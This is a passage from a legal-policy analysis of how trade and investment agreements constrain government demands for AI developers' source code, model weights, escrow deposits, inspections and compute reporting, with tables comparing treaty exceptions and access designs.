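Canada would have a better argument if it imposed a separate duty, requiring every large developer to open its code to inspectors and fining those that refuse, but letting them continue training and selling. The United States would reply that access is still effectively a condition, because a company cannot lawfully stay in business while breaking the law. But another article in the same chapter, on where companies keep their computers, covers any condition "for conducting business", which suggests that the negotiators deliberately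 chose narrower wording for source code. A fine large enough to drive a company out of Canada would weaken Canada's argument.

Britain and the EU cannot make this argument to each other as easily, because the opening of Article 207 bans any requirement to give access to source code and does not mention sale. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* quotes this opening but still describes the article as a ban on demands made "as a condition of market entry", so the idea that these clauses concern market entry persists even where the wording is absent.

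### Whose software it is

Whether a clause protects software depends on the nationality of the software's owner, which may not be the company that receives the demand. If Canada orders a Canadian cloud company to hand over OpenAI's inference code, USMCA protects the code because an American company owns it. USMCA does not protect DeepSeek's own software, even when an American company in Canada uses it to run a model, because the owner is Chinese. Developers also build on open-source programs that belong to other people, and they cannot claim those parts as their own.

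A government could also dispute whether the developer owns the weights in the sense the clause requires, because it is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in numbers that no human wrote. The developer would answer that it owns the software as a whole, including the weights.

### The wider promise in the ARTs

The ARTs come much closer to covering weights because they have a longer list of protected items. Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), for example, includes "a particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge". A frontier model is a particular technology in ordinary speech, so nobody has to decide whether its weights are code.

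Proprietary knowledge ordinarily means know-how that a company owns and keeps secret. Malaysia could object that weights are only numbers, which nobody at the company knows the way an engineer knows a recipe. But the phrase ends a list that includes technology, production processes and source code, and secret weights are valuable for much the same reasons. Published weights would not be proprietary in this sense.

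Malaysia has in effect accepted a wide reading of the article. Its trade ministry (MITI) says in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that the article protects "technology, source code, or trade secrets", and developers generally treat their model weights as trade secrets. The ministry wrote this for the public, not as a joint interpretation with the United States. Still, if the agreement takes effect, Malaysia would find it awkward to tell Washington that the article covers less.

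The same words could cover documents that USMCA does not, such as an unpublished account of how a developer prepared its training data. They could even cover a black-box test, if it counts as access to a technology. That reading is weaker, because customers get the same access and the other items on the list would help a competitor make the product.

A condition for "doing business" is also broader than a condition of sale. It would include a rule that a company must admit inspectors before training a model in a Malaysian data centre. But the ART protects less than USMCA in one respect. It only forbids demands on "U.S. persons", regardless of who owns the technology, so it might not stop Malaysia from ordering a Malaysian cloud company to hand over an American developer's weights.

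The article's exception for specific investigations and inspections mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A developer could therefore argue that the ban covers its weights but the exception does not. A regulator in Canada would want to show that weights are not source code, but a regulator in Malaysia could lose the exception by making the same argument.

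## Which inspections do the source code clauses still allow?

Most source code clauses allow a regulator to read a developer's code while inspecting a particular model. It is less clear whether they allow a law under which inspectors read the code of every powerful model before its release. The CPTPP gives regulators no express right to read code.

Which inspections are still allowed depends on the exceptions in each clause. These exceptions matter mainly when a government demands training or inference code, though under the ARTs they may matter for weights too. The table lists them roughly from narrowest to widest.

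| Agreement | Who may demand source code | For what |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | No regulator, expressly | A government may order changes to code, but it has no stated right to see code outside patent matters |
| USMCA, the US-Japan agreement and nine ARTs | A regulator or court | A "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
| US-Malaysia ART, Article 3.4 | A regulator or court | The same, with further exceptions for critical infrastructure, financial regulation and government purchasing |
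| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | A court, tribunal, competition authority or regulator | Court orders, competition cases, and public safety "with regard to users online" |
| UK-Ukraine agreement, Article 132-P | A regulator, court or designated conformity assessment body | Any investigation, inspection or similar step, and remedies that follow it |
| UK-Singapore agreement, Article 8.61-K | The same three | The same, and monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and other standards |

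The middle of the order is debatable because the EU-UK exception for regulators covers fewer subjects than USMCA's but does not require an inspection to be specific.

### What the CPTPP leaves a regulator

A CPTPP government may require a developer to modify its code so that the software complies with the law. Britain could therefore order a Japanese developer to add a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. But Britain could check the filter only by testing the model, without seeing the code. Jones and colleagues criticise this restriction because they consider access to code essential for auditing AI.

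The article also preserves court orders in patent disputes. A developer could argue that negotiators would not have mentioned patent orders unless they thought other orders for source code might breach the ban. Britain would reply that access is not a condition of sale, and so needs no exception, as long as the developer can keep selling during the dispute. That reply fails if Britain keeps the model off the market until inspectors have read the code.

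The CPTPP could also block an inspection that another agreement allows. Britain and Singapore's digital agreement has the widest exception in the table, but that exception only stops "this Article" from blocking an inspection. Singapore could still complain under the CPTPP, at least about mass-market software. Britain would struggle to argue that the wider exception had replaced the CPTPP's narrower text, because it joined the CPTPP after the digital agreement took effect.

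### Does "specific inspection" cover a standing law?

Suppose Canada required inspectors to examine every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its inference code, before anyone could buy it. The law would make access to code a condition of sale, so when OpenAI's next model crossed the threshold, Canada would have to rely on USMCA's exception for specific inspections.

Irion thinks the exception would not help because it covers only powers that regulators and courts use case by case, after something has gone wrong. On this reading, a law that requires conformity assessment or certification breaches the clause. Jones and colleagues report the same criticism of the American texts, that they leave no room for advance regulation like the EU's AI Act. An article in Policy Options goes further, claiming that Canadian regulators can obtain code only after harm has occurred and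 somebody has filed a complaint. In *Source Code*, a report for consumer groups on the right to repair, Rosborough (2025) also calls USMCA's exemptions narrow and case-by-case.

These four opinions are not independent, since Irion is one of Jones's co-authors and their criticism comes from an earlier article by Jones and two others. All of these writers also want governments to loosen or drop the clauses, and a strict reading helps their case. CCIA wants to keep the clauses, yet it also reads the ARTs as blocking disclosure through certification, though industry has its own reason to prefer a strict reading.

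There are good arguments for reading the exception narrowly. The word "specific" must exclude something, most obviously an inspection that applies to every company. Most of the neighbouring terms, such as enforcement action and judicial proceeding, describe cases with a named target. The exception also lets a regulator require a company to "preserve" its code, which is what lawyers tell a client to do with its records when a dispute begins. The strongest argument is that a looser reading would leave the ban with little effect. If a government could escape the ban by calling every handover an inspection, it could make demands like those in China's 2014 banking rules, the kind of practice that prompted the ban.

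The permissive reading has much less published support, but it is still a serious one. On this reading, "specific" describes the inspection, not the law that authorises it, because every regulator needs a standing law before it can inspect anything. An inspection of one named OpenAI model would therefore be specific even if another official were doing the same at Anthropic.

The word "inspection" helps Canada too. Inspectors visit restaurants and aircraft on a schedule, without suspecting wrongdoing, and "investigation" already covers regulators who do suspect it. American bank supervisors use "examination" for a check they carry out at most banks every 12 to 18 months. American usage matters because the United States has put the same list of words into twelve agreements. If "inspection" and "examination" meant only an inquiry into a suspected offence, they would add almost nothing to "investigation",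 and adjudicators try to avoid readings that make words redundant. The Policy Options article mentions investigations and judicial proceedings but leaves out "inspection" and "examination", and USMCA's text does not require harm or a complaint.

Canada could add that a regulator usually imposes no condition of sale when it investigates a product already on the market and lets the company keep selling it. If the exception covered only those investigations, it would mostly permit what the ban already allowed. The United States could answer that regulators sometimes suspend sales during an investigation, and that negotiators often write exceptions just to reassure people.

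Britain's newer agreements drop the word "specific", and Jones and colleagues read them as allowing regulation in advance. The clause in the trade agreement that Britain and India signed in July 2025 also seems fairly permissive. It lets a regulator or court order access for some investigations, law enforcement or "regulatory ends", according to a summary by the Indian law firm JSA (2025). These changes suggest that British negotiators saw "specific" as a real limit, but they are weak evidence of what the United States, Canada and Mexico meant by the word in 2018.

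The outcome would probably depend on how the law demanded code. A law that made every developer file its source code before release would probably fail, because no official would have decided to inspect anything and the demand would look much like China's. Canada would have a much better chance if its law required a regulator to test every powerful model but let it demand code only after a separate decision. That decision could name the model, identify the code inspectors needed and explain why outside testing was not enough. The EU's Article 92 works roughly this way, so a Canadian copy would probably fit the exception.

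The hardest case is one where the regulator issues a separate decision for each model but always demands the same code. The United States would argue that the separate decisions are a formality. Canada would reply that officials who check every aircraft before it flies are still inspecting particular aircraft. A panel could rule for either side, though Canada's argument would be stronger if its regulator sometimes decided that it did not need the code.

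### Public safety "with regard to users online"

Under the EU-UK agreement, the subject of a regulator's inspections is more of a problem than the fact that they are routine. The exception to its source code clause covers demands under laws on the "protection of public safety with regard to users online". A law about chatbots that give dangerous advice to teenagers clearly fits that description.

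It suits tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons less well, because most of the victims would not be users of the model. The European Commission could argue that the phrase includes the public's safety from what users do online. A British-owned developer would answer that it covers only the users' own safety. The Commission's argument is reasonable when the model is on sale to the public, but weaker when only the developer's own staff use it.

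Approval before release raises another difficulty, because the same article deals with certification procedures separately and refers to the treaty's general exceptions for them. A developer could infer from this that the exception for regulators does not cover certification.

### Private auditors and safety institutes

USMCA's ban covers a law that makes a developer show its source code to a private auditor, because the ban applies no matter who receives the code. The exception covers only disclosure "to the regulatory body". If an auditor working under the Illinois law needed to read a Canadian developer's code, Illinois could not rely on the exception merely because its law required the audit. Illinois would have a stronger case if a regulator demanded the code and hired the auditor to examine it on the regulator's behalf, under the regulator's secrecy rules. The ban does not apply if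 the developer voluntarily lets an auditor read its code.

Britain's agreements with Singapore and Ukraine help private auditors more, because they also allow a "designated conformity assessment body" to demand source code. In product regulation, such bodies are often private laboratories that test goods against a standard. Jones and colleagues warn that the Ukrainian agreement does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an AI auditing firm would qualify. Britain could reduce the doubt by designating the firm. Under the Ukrainian agreement, the firm must also operate in Britain or Ukraine. An auditor picked only by the developer would have a weak claim to be designated. Trade unions, consumer groups and academic researchers are outside the exception unless they work for one of the listed bodies.

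A government safety institute may not qualify either. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models by agreement with their developers, and voluntary testing raises no treaty problem. If Parliament gave the institute power to demand code, a developer might object that it was a research body, not a regulator. Britain could reply that any body with legal powers to check companies' compliance is a regulator, whatever its name. Britain could avoid the argument by leaving the power with an existing regulator and letting the institute's staff do the technical work.

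Governments can also ask for source code when they buy software. Jones and colleagues note that digital trade chapters typically exclude government purchasing, so a health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless its experts could read the code. But this does not help much if the ministry buys a diagnostic tool built on another company's model, because the exclusion may cover the ministry's dealings with its supplier but not with the model's developer. The exclusion may also not apply when a private contractor runs a public service and chooses the software.

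### Monitoring and resident evaluators

USMCA's exception covers specific inspections, which suits frontier AI poorly because developers keep changing their models, and the code that runs them, after an inspection ends. A regulator could open a new inspection for each major version, or define one inspection to include updates over the following few months. It could also order the developer to preserve the code of each version, so that investigators could examine the right one after an accident. A permanent right to inspect the developer's current code would be hard to describe as a specific inspection.

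The UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) is the only text in the table that expressly allows monitoring. It covers "codes of conduct and other standards", which would naturally include a technical standard for testing dangerous abilities. A developer might argue that an ordinary statutory duty is a law and not a standard, so a government relying on these words should preferably put its safety requirements in a published standard. Much monitoring needs no exception under any of the agreements, because officials can learn a lot from incident reports and repeated black-box tests without seeing source code.

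Stationing the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators at a developer's offices would not by itself breach a source code clause, because being on site does not give them access to code. If the evaluators had a permanent login to a Canadian developer's code, however, the United States would have the same difficulty with USMCA as a regulator that monitors continuously. The United States could instead give them access to other systems by default and issue a separate order whenever they needed code for a particular model.

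Britain's agreements with Singapore and Ukraine also let governments demand source code as part of a remedy. For example, if a British inspector found that a Ukrainian developer had hidden a dangerous fault, Britain could require continuing access to the code to check that the developer had repaired it, even if it could not have demanded that access at the start.

### The gap in the ARTs

In all ten ARTs, including Malaysia's, the ban may cover weights, but the exception for inspections covers only source code and algorithms.

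If Indonesia's ART were in force, an Indonesian regulator investigating an American chatbot after an accident could demand the inference code, but the developer could refuse access to the weights that the code loads. The developer might also withhold an unpublished account of its training methods, which a Canadian regulator could probably demand under USMCA.

The mismatch may be an accident. The ban resembles a rule in American investment treaties against forcing investors to transfer technology, while the exception closely follows USMCA's source code article. Indonesia could argue that nobody intended to let inspectors read a program but not the file it needs to run. The United States would reply that the words are clear, and no panel could overrule it.

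Indonesia has a better argument if the developer can stay in business even when it refuses inspectors access to the weights, because access is then not a condition for doing business and the ban does not apply. This argument would help with an inspection after an accident, but not with one required before Indonesia licensed the model.

Malaysia negotiated a longer list of exceptions, which closes part of the gap. One lets it require access to "software used for critical infrastructure", to the extent needed to keep that infrastructure working. Because the exception refers to software and not just source code, Malaysia could argue that it includes the weights of a model that helps run the power grid. Another exempts measures taken for prudential reasons, which ordinarily means keeping banks and the financial system sound. The central bank could use it to inspect a model that banks rely on.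 Neither exception would help an inspector check a general-purpose chatbot for knowledge of biological weapons.

Malaysia's list also excludes government purchasing, as do the agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador and Indonesia. In those five countries a ministry could ask to inspect a model's weights before buying it. The source code articles that CCIA reproduces from the other five ARTs contain no such exclusion.

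### Keeping the code secret

All these agreements except the CPTPP require a regulator that obtains source code to guard against its unauthorised disclosure. Under USMCA the safeguards are a condition of the exception, so a regulator without them cannot rely on the exception. The agreement between Britain and Ukraine makes the duty more detailed, requiring each to limit access to the code, and its use, to "those who are essential to the performance of that activity only".

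To meet this duty, an inspectorate could keep a list of the people allowed to see the code, have them read it on the developer's machines, and record what they opened. If it took copies away, it would need to store them securely and delete them when the work was over. It would also need rules for inspectors who leave to work for a rival developer. The government might have to exempt the code from freedom of information requests and let judges hear evidence about it in private.

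The government's duty is to provide safeguards, not to guarantee secrecy, so a leak alone would not prove that it had broken the treaty. But a leak would be strong evidence that the safeguards were poor, especially if the inspectorate had kept copies it did not need.

Footnotes in USMCA and Britain's agreements with Singapore and Ukraine also provide that making code available to inspectors does not harm its status as a trade secret. A company can lose trade secret protection by failing to keep information secret, so a competitor accused of stealing code might otherwise argue that the developer had already given it to the government.

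The clauses are less clear about how far an inspectorate may share code with other parts of government. The text published by the UK Government would make it difficult for Britain to pass a Ukrainian developer's code to an intelligence agency for purposes unrelated to the inspection, because only people essential to the inspection may use it. USMCA forbids only "unauthorized" disclosure, so a government might claim that its own law authorised the sharing. The developer would object that a safeguard is worthless if the government can waive it at will.

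The EU's inspection rules could raise a similar dispute with Britain, because they let the Commission require a developer to switch off its logging during a test. A British-owned developer could complain that this removes a safeguard for its code. The Commission could answer that complaint better if it kept its own record of what the evaluators saw and copied.

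## Would compulsory deposit of model weights break trade-secret or technology-transfer rules?

A government could probably make developers deposit their model weights without breaking the WTO's trade-secret rules, as long as it kept the weights secret. The bigger legal risk comes from investment agreements that ban forced technology transfer, and it depends heavily on who receives the copy. The wording of those bans covers deposit with a private escrow company more clearly than deposit with the government, even though private escrow may seem gentler.

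### Are weights a trade secret?

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, applies more widely than any source code clause, and it protects American developers in the EU and China, where no such clause does. Article 39 covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of a closed model are secret in this sense. People who work with such information must not generally know it or be able to get it easily, at least "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". This wording protects the whole arrangement of weights, which matters because a single weight reveals nothing. Millions of customers use the model, but they receive only its answers. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, and may get something similar, but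 it won't have the original weights. Weights that a developer has published, like those of DeepSeek's R1, are not secret.

Closed weights are also valuable because they are secret. If everybody had them, cloud companies could rent out the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

A developer that encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them should meet the reasonable-steps requirement, but one that lets any employee take them home on a laptop might not. Depositing a copy because the law requires it should not count as carelessness, since a confidential deposit does not make the weights generally known. A USMCA footnote settles this for source code but does not mention weights, so an escrow law should settle the point itself.

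### May a regulator demand a secret?

Paragraph 2 of Article 39 requires governments to let the owner of a secret prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Examples in a footnote include breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading somebody else to commit either. They also include acquiring a secret from somebody who obtained it in such a way, if the person acquiring it knew this or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

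A regulator that collects weights under a published law does none of these things. The developer has not consented, but Article 39 covers only conduct that is also dishonest by commercial standards. The article presents this protection as part of an older rule against unfair competition, Article 10bis of the Paris Convention. In 2018 a WTO panel considered that rule when it upheld Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. The panel treated an act of competition as something companies do to compete in a market, not something a government does merely by regulating them.

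The developer's best reply is that the footnote introduces its examples with the words "at least", so other conduct can be dishonest too. If a government collected weights under a safety law and gave them to a favoured local company, it would be hard to call that honest. But this objection concerns misuse of the weights and does not show that the government broke the rule by asking for them.

Paragraph 3 also helps the regulator. It applies when a government requires companies to submit secret test data before it approves medicines or farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. If the data took considerable effort to produce, the government must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also keep them confidential, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or it has taken steps to prevent such use. These rules would make little sense if paragraph 2 already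 prohibited regulators from demanding secrets as a condition of sale.

Paragraph 3 of TRIPS Article 39 adds duties for regulators that require test data on pharmaceuticals or agricultural chemicals. A developer could argue that negotiators accepted such demands only for these two industries, but regulators do not get their permission to ask for data from this paragraph. Its duties do not extend to AI, so TRIPS has no rule for model weights as specific as the one that obliges governments to protect a pesticide maker's toxicity studies.

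Governments' laws fit the view that regulators may demand trade secrets. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, for example, leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. One member's law does not determine what TRIPS means for everyone, but the governments that signed it would not have expected it to ban all such demands.

Paragraph 2 matters more if the weights leak. An official who sold them to a rival would commit a breach of confidence, and the developer must be able to sue, at least against a rival that knew where the weights came from. A law that gave everyone involved immunity would probably break Article 39. It is less clear that a government would break it merely by storing the weights carelessly and losing them to hackers, because the developer could still sue the thieves if it could find them.

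Once anyone can download the weights, a lawsuit would do little for the developer, because the weights are no longer secret and trade-secret law offers no way to make them secret again.

### What USMCA adds

USMCA protects trade secrets in more detail than TRIPS. Its intellectual property chapter (International Trade Administration, 2023) covers information with potential as well as actual commercial value, which helps protect models that developers have not yet released. It also expressly requires that owners be able to stop state-owned enterprises from misappropriating their secrets. If Canada passed OpenAI's deposited weights to a state-owned AI company, the United States would have a clearer complaint than under TRIPS. The chapter requires criminal penalties for wilful misappropriation, though governments may limit these to certain cases, such as theft for financial gain.

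Article 20.77 applies to civil, criminal and regulatory proceedings in which companies may submit trade secrets to a court or government body. Each government must forbid its officials to disclose those secrets without authority and outside their official duties, and the penalties must include fines, suspension or dismissal, and imprisonment. Like paragraph 3 of Article 39, this rule would be pointless if regulators could never receive trade secrets.

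The rule has several gaps that matter for escrow. It covers only officials of the central government, so it would not apply to an inspector working for Illinois or Quebec, or to the staff of a private escrow company. The article's title refers to unauthorised "disclosure or use", but its text forbids only disclosure, so an official who secretly ran a deposited model for private profit might not break it. A developer could also argue about whether a permanent deposit is part of any "proceeding". Canada could close all these gaps in its own escrow law, and the same safeguards would help it defend that law against a complaint about forced technology transfer.

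### When does a deposit become a forced transfer?

Some investment agreements restrict the conditions a government can place on foreign investors, known as performance requirements. USMCA's Article 14.10 forbids a government from making an investor give a "technology, a production process, or other proprietary knowledge" to "a person in its ..." (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). The CPTPP incorporates Article 9.10 of the TPP, which is almost the same but refers to "a particular technology" (Global Affairs Canada, *Consolidated TPP Text*).

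Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) apply such bans to AI inspection in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, a study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) and the law firm Cooley. They imagine a state that approves a foreign AI company only if the company gives local authorities access to its algorithm or models. They think this might be a forbidden performance requirement, because the company would have to transfer proprietary knowledge to "an enterprise or authority" in the country. If they are right, even an inspection in which no copy leaves the developer's building could break the ban. But their example meets only some of the conditions in the treaty texts.

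Both articles apply only if the deposit requirement concerns a foreign company's investment in the country, such as a subsidiary or a data centre. A developer that serves Canadian customers entirely from Texas may not have one. Lightfoot and colleagues themselves warn that a technology company with no local presence may count as a trader and not an investor. If the developer does have an investment, its nationality matters less than under a source code clause, because both articles also protect investors from countries outside the agreement. Britain has therefore promised its CPTPP partners not to force OpenAI's London office to hand over technology, although the United States is not a member. Japan could complain if Britain broke that promise, but it seems to have little reason to.

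The ban on forced technology transfer covers any "requirement" to transfer technology. A footnote in the International Trade Administration's text of the investment chapter excludes conditions attached to an "advantage" from that term. The article lists what governments may not ask for in return for an advantage, and technology transfer is not on the list. Canada could therefore offer free time on a public supercomputer to developers that deposit their weights. It could not easily call permission to sell a model an advantage, because the ban would then never apply to conditions for entering the market, which are the conditions that worry investors most.

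USMCA's source code clause forbids demands for "transfer of, or access to" code, whereas Article 14.10, in a different chapter, mentions only transfer. The difference suggests that access alone is not a transfer, so an inspector who studies weights on the developer's own machines has probably not received one. Delivering a complete copy is different, because the recipient then has the technology. A government could reasonably argue that technology is transferred only when the recipient can use it, and that nobody can use a sealed copy, but no tribunal is known to have tested this argument on model weights.

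**A technology.** Weights easily qualify as technology or proprietary knowledge, so a government gains nothing here by arguing that they are not code.

**A recipient in the territory.** It is doubtful whether a regulator is a "person". Another part of Article 14.10 refers to technology "of the Party or of a person of the Party", which distinguishes the government from persons. The unratified EU-China investment agreement is clearer. As Lightfoot and colleagues quote it, the recipient must be "a natural person or an enterprise", with no mention of the "authority" in their example. A developer could answer that inspectors are natural persons, and that a state laboratory with its own legal identity could be an enterprise because USMCA's definition includes government-owned bodies. It could add that the ban would be easy to evade if a ministry could take the technology and then hand it to a local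 company. A panel would probably take that objection seriously if the government had passed the weights to a company, but less seriously if they had stayed in the vault.

The ban in both agreements does not apply to laws that require companies to disclose proprietary information, if those laws fall within the scope of Article 39 of TRIPS and comply with it. If Article 39 lets regulators demand trade secrets as long as they protect them, a well-guarded deposit of model weights should qualify for this exception.

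The developer could use the government's earlier argument against it. If Article 39 is about dishonest dealings between companies, a safety law is outside its scope, and the exception covers little more than test data for medicines and farm chemicals. The developer might also argue that handing over a working product goes beyond disclosing information. The government could reply that Article 39 protects undisclosed information of every kind, so a law that requires disclosure of such information and protects it is within the article's scope. The government has the better argument, because if negotiators had wanted to exempt only chemical test data, they could have cited paragraph 3 alone. But the exception would be much harder to use if the government had no serious plan for protecting the weights.

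The articles also exempt government purchasing and certain remedies for breaches of competition law from the ban. They allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to secure compliance with laws that are consistent with the agreement, provided the government does not apply those measures arbitrarily or as disguised protectionism. A deposit is harder to justify as necessary if inspectors could do the same work on the developer's premises. Both agreements also have a looser exception for "legitimate public welfare objectives", but it does not apply to the ban on technology transfer.

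Lightfoot and colleagues' example is therefore weak if an authority only examines the model. It treats access as a transfer and an authority as an enterprise, and it does not address the exception for disclosures consistent with Article 39. The study also quotes USMCA Article 14.10's rule against favouring local goods and services, not its rule on technology. The claim is much stronger if the state makes the developer give a copy to a local company.

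The study says only that such a condition "might" break a treaty. It also notes that most bilateral investment treaties do not specifically prohibit performance requirements, so many countries have no such ban to break. Two of its three authors work at Cooley, which advises technology companies, so the argument should be checked but not dismissed for that reason.

But tribunals will not necessarily accept a government's description of its law. In *Mobil and Murphy v. Canada*, which the study also discusses, a Canadian petroleum board required offshore oil companies to spend a share of their revenue on research in the province. The tribunal found that this broke the North American Free Trade Agreement, USMCA's predecessor, because the companies would in practice have to buy local goods or services. A government could likewise lose if it calls its demand a cybersecurity check but the demand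 in practice transfers the technology to someone else. The case does not help a developer whose weights stay on its own machines.

### Four ways to arrange access

The risk an escrow law carries depends on who holds the weights and whether the holder can use them. The table compares three kinds of deposit with inspection on the developer's premises, which is not escrow but can serve some of the same purposes. The middle column covers the bans in USMCA and the CPTPP.

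| Design | Risk under the transfer bans | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds a copy | Moderate. A copy changes hands, but the government may not be a "person" | High. There is another complete copy, and spies know who has it |
| Private company holds a copy | Highest if the company is in the country | High, and perhaps higher if its security is weaker |
| Encrypted copy with a split key | Lower until somebody opens it | Much lower until somebody opens it |
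| Inspection on the developer's premises | Lowest. Nothing changes hands | Lowest, because there is no new copy |

**A copy held by the government** is the easiest to use in an emergency, since officials need nobody else's help to open it. The government would defend the law by arguing that it is not itself a person in its own territory and that its safeguards satisfy Article 39. Both arguments would be weaker if the law let intelligence agencies or a public research laboratory use the model for their own purposes. A leak could also lead to an expropriation claim. Lightfoot and colleagues list a pending case, *Einarsson v. Canada*, in which shareholders of a seismic survey company object to Canada's disclosure of the company's proprietary data.

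The risk of theft grows with the number of governments that hold a copy of the weights. Suppose each place that stores them has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft each year, a figure invented for illustration. If only the developer has the weights, the yearly risk is 1 per cent. If ten governments also hold copies, there are eleven places to steal from, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or more than 10 per cent. Some governments would guard the weights better than others, but careful security in one country does not prevent theft of the same file from another.

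**Having a private company hold the copy** keeps the weights away from officials who might misuse them. But an escrow company in the country is legally an enterprise, and therefore clearly a person in the territory. The government could no longer argue that it was the only recipient, and would have to rely on the seal or on an exception. USMCA's penalties for officials would not apply to the company's staff, so the escrow law would need its own penalties for them. The company could promise to pay compensation for a leak, but it probably could not afford to cover the loss of a frontier model.

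A government could avoid much of the legal problem by accepting a deposit abroad. If Canada let OpenAI leave its weights with an escrow company in the United States, nobody in Canada would receive them until somebody opened the deposit. But Canada would then depend on the United States not to block their release, perhaps just when the two governments disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

**An encrypted copy with a split key** prevents any single holder from opening the deposit. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves them with a custodian. It then splits the key into three shares, keeps one, and gives one each to the regulator and a court. Any two shares are enough to rebuild the key.

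The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979. The key is a number, marked as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on that line. Two points fix the line and therefore reveal the key. Countless lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about where the right line crosses the axis. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, to make this exact.)

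If each share has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is about 0.03 per cent, and the thief still needs the encrypted file. In practice the chances are not independent, because a foreign intelligence service that can break into a regulator may well be able to break into a court. The protection also ends when the holders open the deposit, because they then have an unencrypted copy that somebody can steal.

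A split key also improves the government's legal position. Nobody new can use the technology until two holders combine their shares, so the government can argue that no transfer has happened before then. The developer would reply that it has already lost control of its weights, because the regulator and the court can open the file without the developer's share. The government could require the developer's share to open the file, but then the deposit would be useless if the developer refused to cooperate or lost its share in a bankruptcy.

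The regulator must also make sure that the file contains the right model. Its staff could watch the encryption on the developer's premises and compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with that of the version customers use. They would have to repeat this for each new version.

**Inspection on the developer's premises** is unlikely to breach the transfer bans, because nobody receives a copy of the weights. It carries more risk under the ARTs, whose wording also covers access. Inspectors could leave with valuable knowledge in their notes or memories, so they would need the same secrecy rules as inspectors who read source code. Each additional person who can log in also slightly raises the risk of theft.

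Unlike escrow, this design may leave nothing to inspect if the developer deletes the model or goes bankrupt. A government could require the developer to keep an offline copy of every released version for several years, which would preserve the evidence without moving it. That would not help against a developer willing to break the law, or one whose servers were in a country that would not let the inspectors in. A government that feared either could add a split-key deposit for the most dangerous models and inspect the rest on site.

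## Could compute reporting or release approval breach rules on trade in services?

A government can probably require companies to report their compute without breaching trade rules, unless it sets the threshold so that only foreign companies have to report. Requiring approval before release is more likely to breach them because it can delay or block a foreign company's sales. Requiring companies to keep training hardware in the country is the hardest of the three to defend, at least under USMCA.

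Source code clauses hardly affect compute reporting, because the quantities, dates, locations and customer names in a report are not source code. Under the ARTs, a developer might argue that the size and date of its next training run are "other proprietary knowledge", but a competitor could not use them to make the product. Customer lists and training plans can still be trade secrets, so the regulator should keep them confidential.

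### What the WTO services agreement covers

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) is more likely to apply. It covers government measures "affecting trade in services", including state and provincial ones. A foreign developer can supply a service to Canadian customers by answering their questions from Texas or by opening a Canadian subsidiary. Supply includes production, so a subsidiary's training run in Quebec probably counts even before anyone buys the model.

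The most-favoured-nation duty in GATS applies to almost every service. For example, Canada may not treat American suppliers worse than Chinese ones unless it has listed an exemption. Two stronger duties, national treatment and market access, apply only in sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments, and only on the conditions written there. National treatment requires the country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. Market access forbids certain limits, such as quotas.

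It therefore matters where AI falls in these schedules. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, explains that most governments based their schedules on a 1991 list of 12 sectors and more than 150 subsectors, which nobody has updated. The list does not mention AI. Governments did not have to use it, as Zhang (2016) points out in *Covered or Not Covered*, a WTO staff paper, so a complainant has to start from the wording of the country's own schedule.

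According to Soprana, an AI system sold on its own could count as data processing. The 1991 list puts data processing under both computer services and telecommunications, but computer services fit better because the customer pays for computation rather than signal transmission. AI that forms part of another service belongs with that service. For example, software that reads X-rays would count as a health service, and software that approves loans would count as lending.

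Rented computing fits the old categories too. The United Nations classification behind the list includes time-sharing, in which a customer buys time on somebody else's computer. Cloud computing is a much larger version of that business. China has argued at the WTO that cloud computing is a new service, which might put it outside older commitments. The EU and Australia have argued that a new way of delivering a service does not make the service new. WTO rulings support their view, since the Appellate Body has treated the 1991 list as exhaustive and read China's promise on sound recordings to include online music.

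Most rich economies, including Canada, listed computer services in the 1990s, so many AI services are probably covered. USMCA and many other newer agreements go further and apply national treatment to all services except those a government has excluded.

### A threshold that catches only foreign companies

Suppose Canada requires some developers to report their compute and get approval before releasing a model. The rules cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies and figures in this table are invented.

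| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six American companies | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Yes |
| First Canadian company | 4 × 10^25 | $300 million | No |
| Second Canadian company | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | No |
| A Chinese company | 8 × 10^25 | $900 million | No |

The law does not mention nationality, but every company it covers is American. Under GATS, identical rules can still be discriminatory if they modify "the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic suppliers. The United States would argue that this law does. If approval takes eight weeks and a leading model stays ahead of rivals for about six months, an American developer loses nearly a third of that time. The second Canadian company can release its model immediately.

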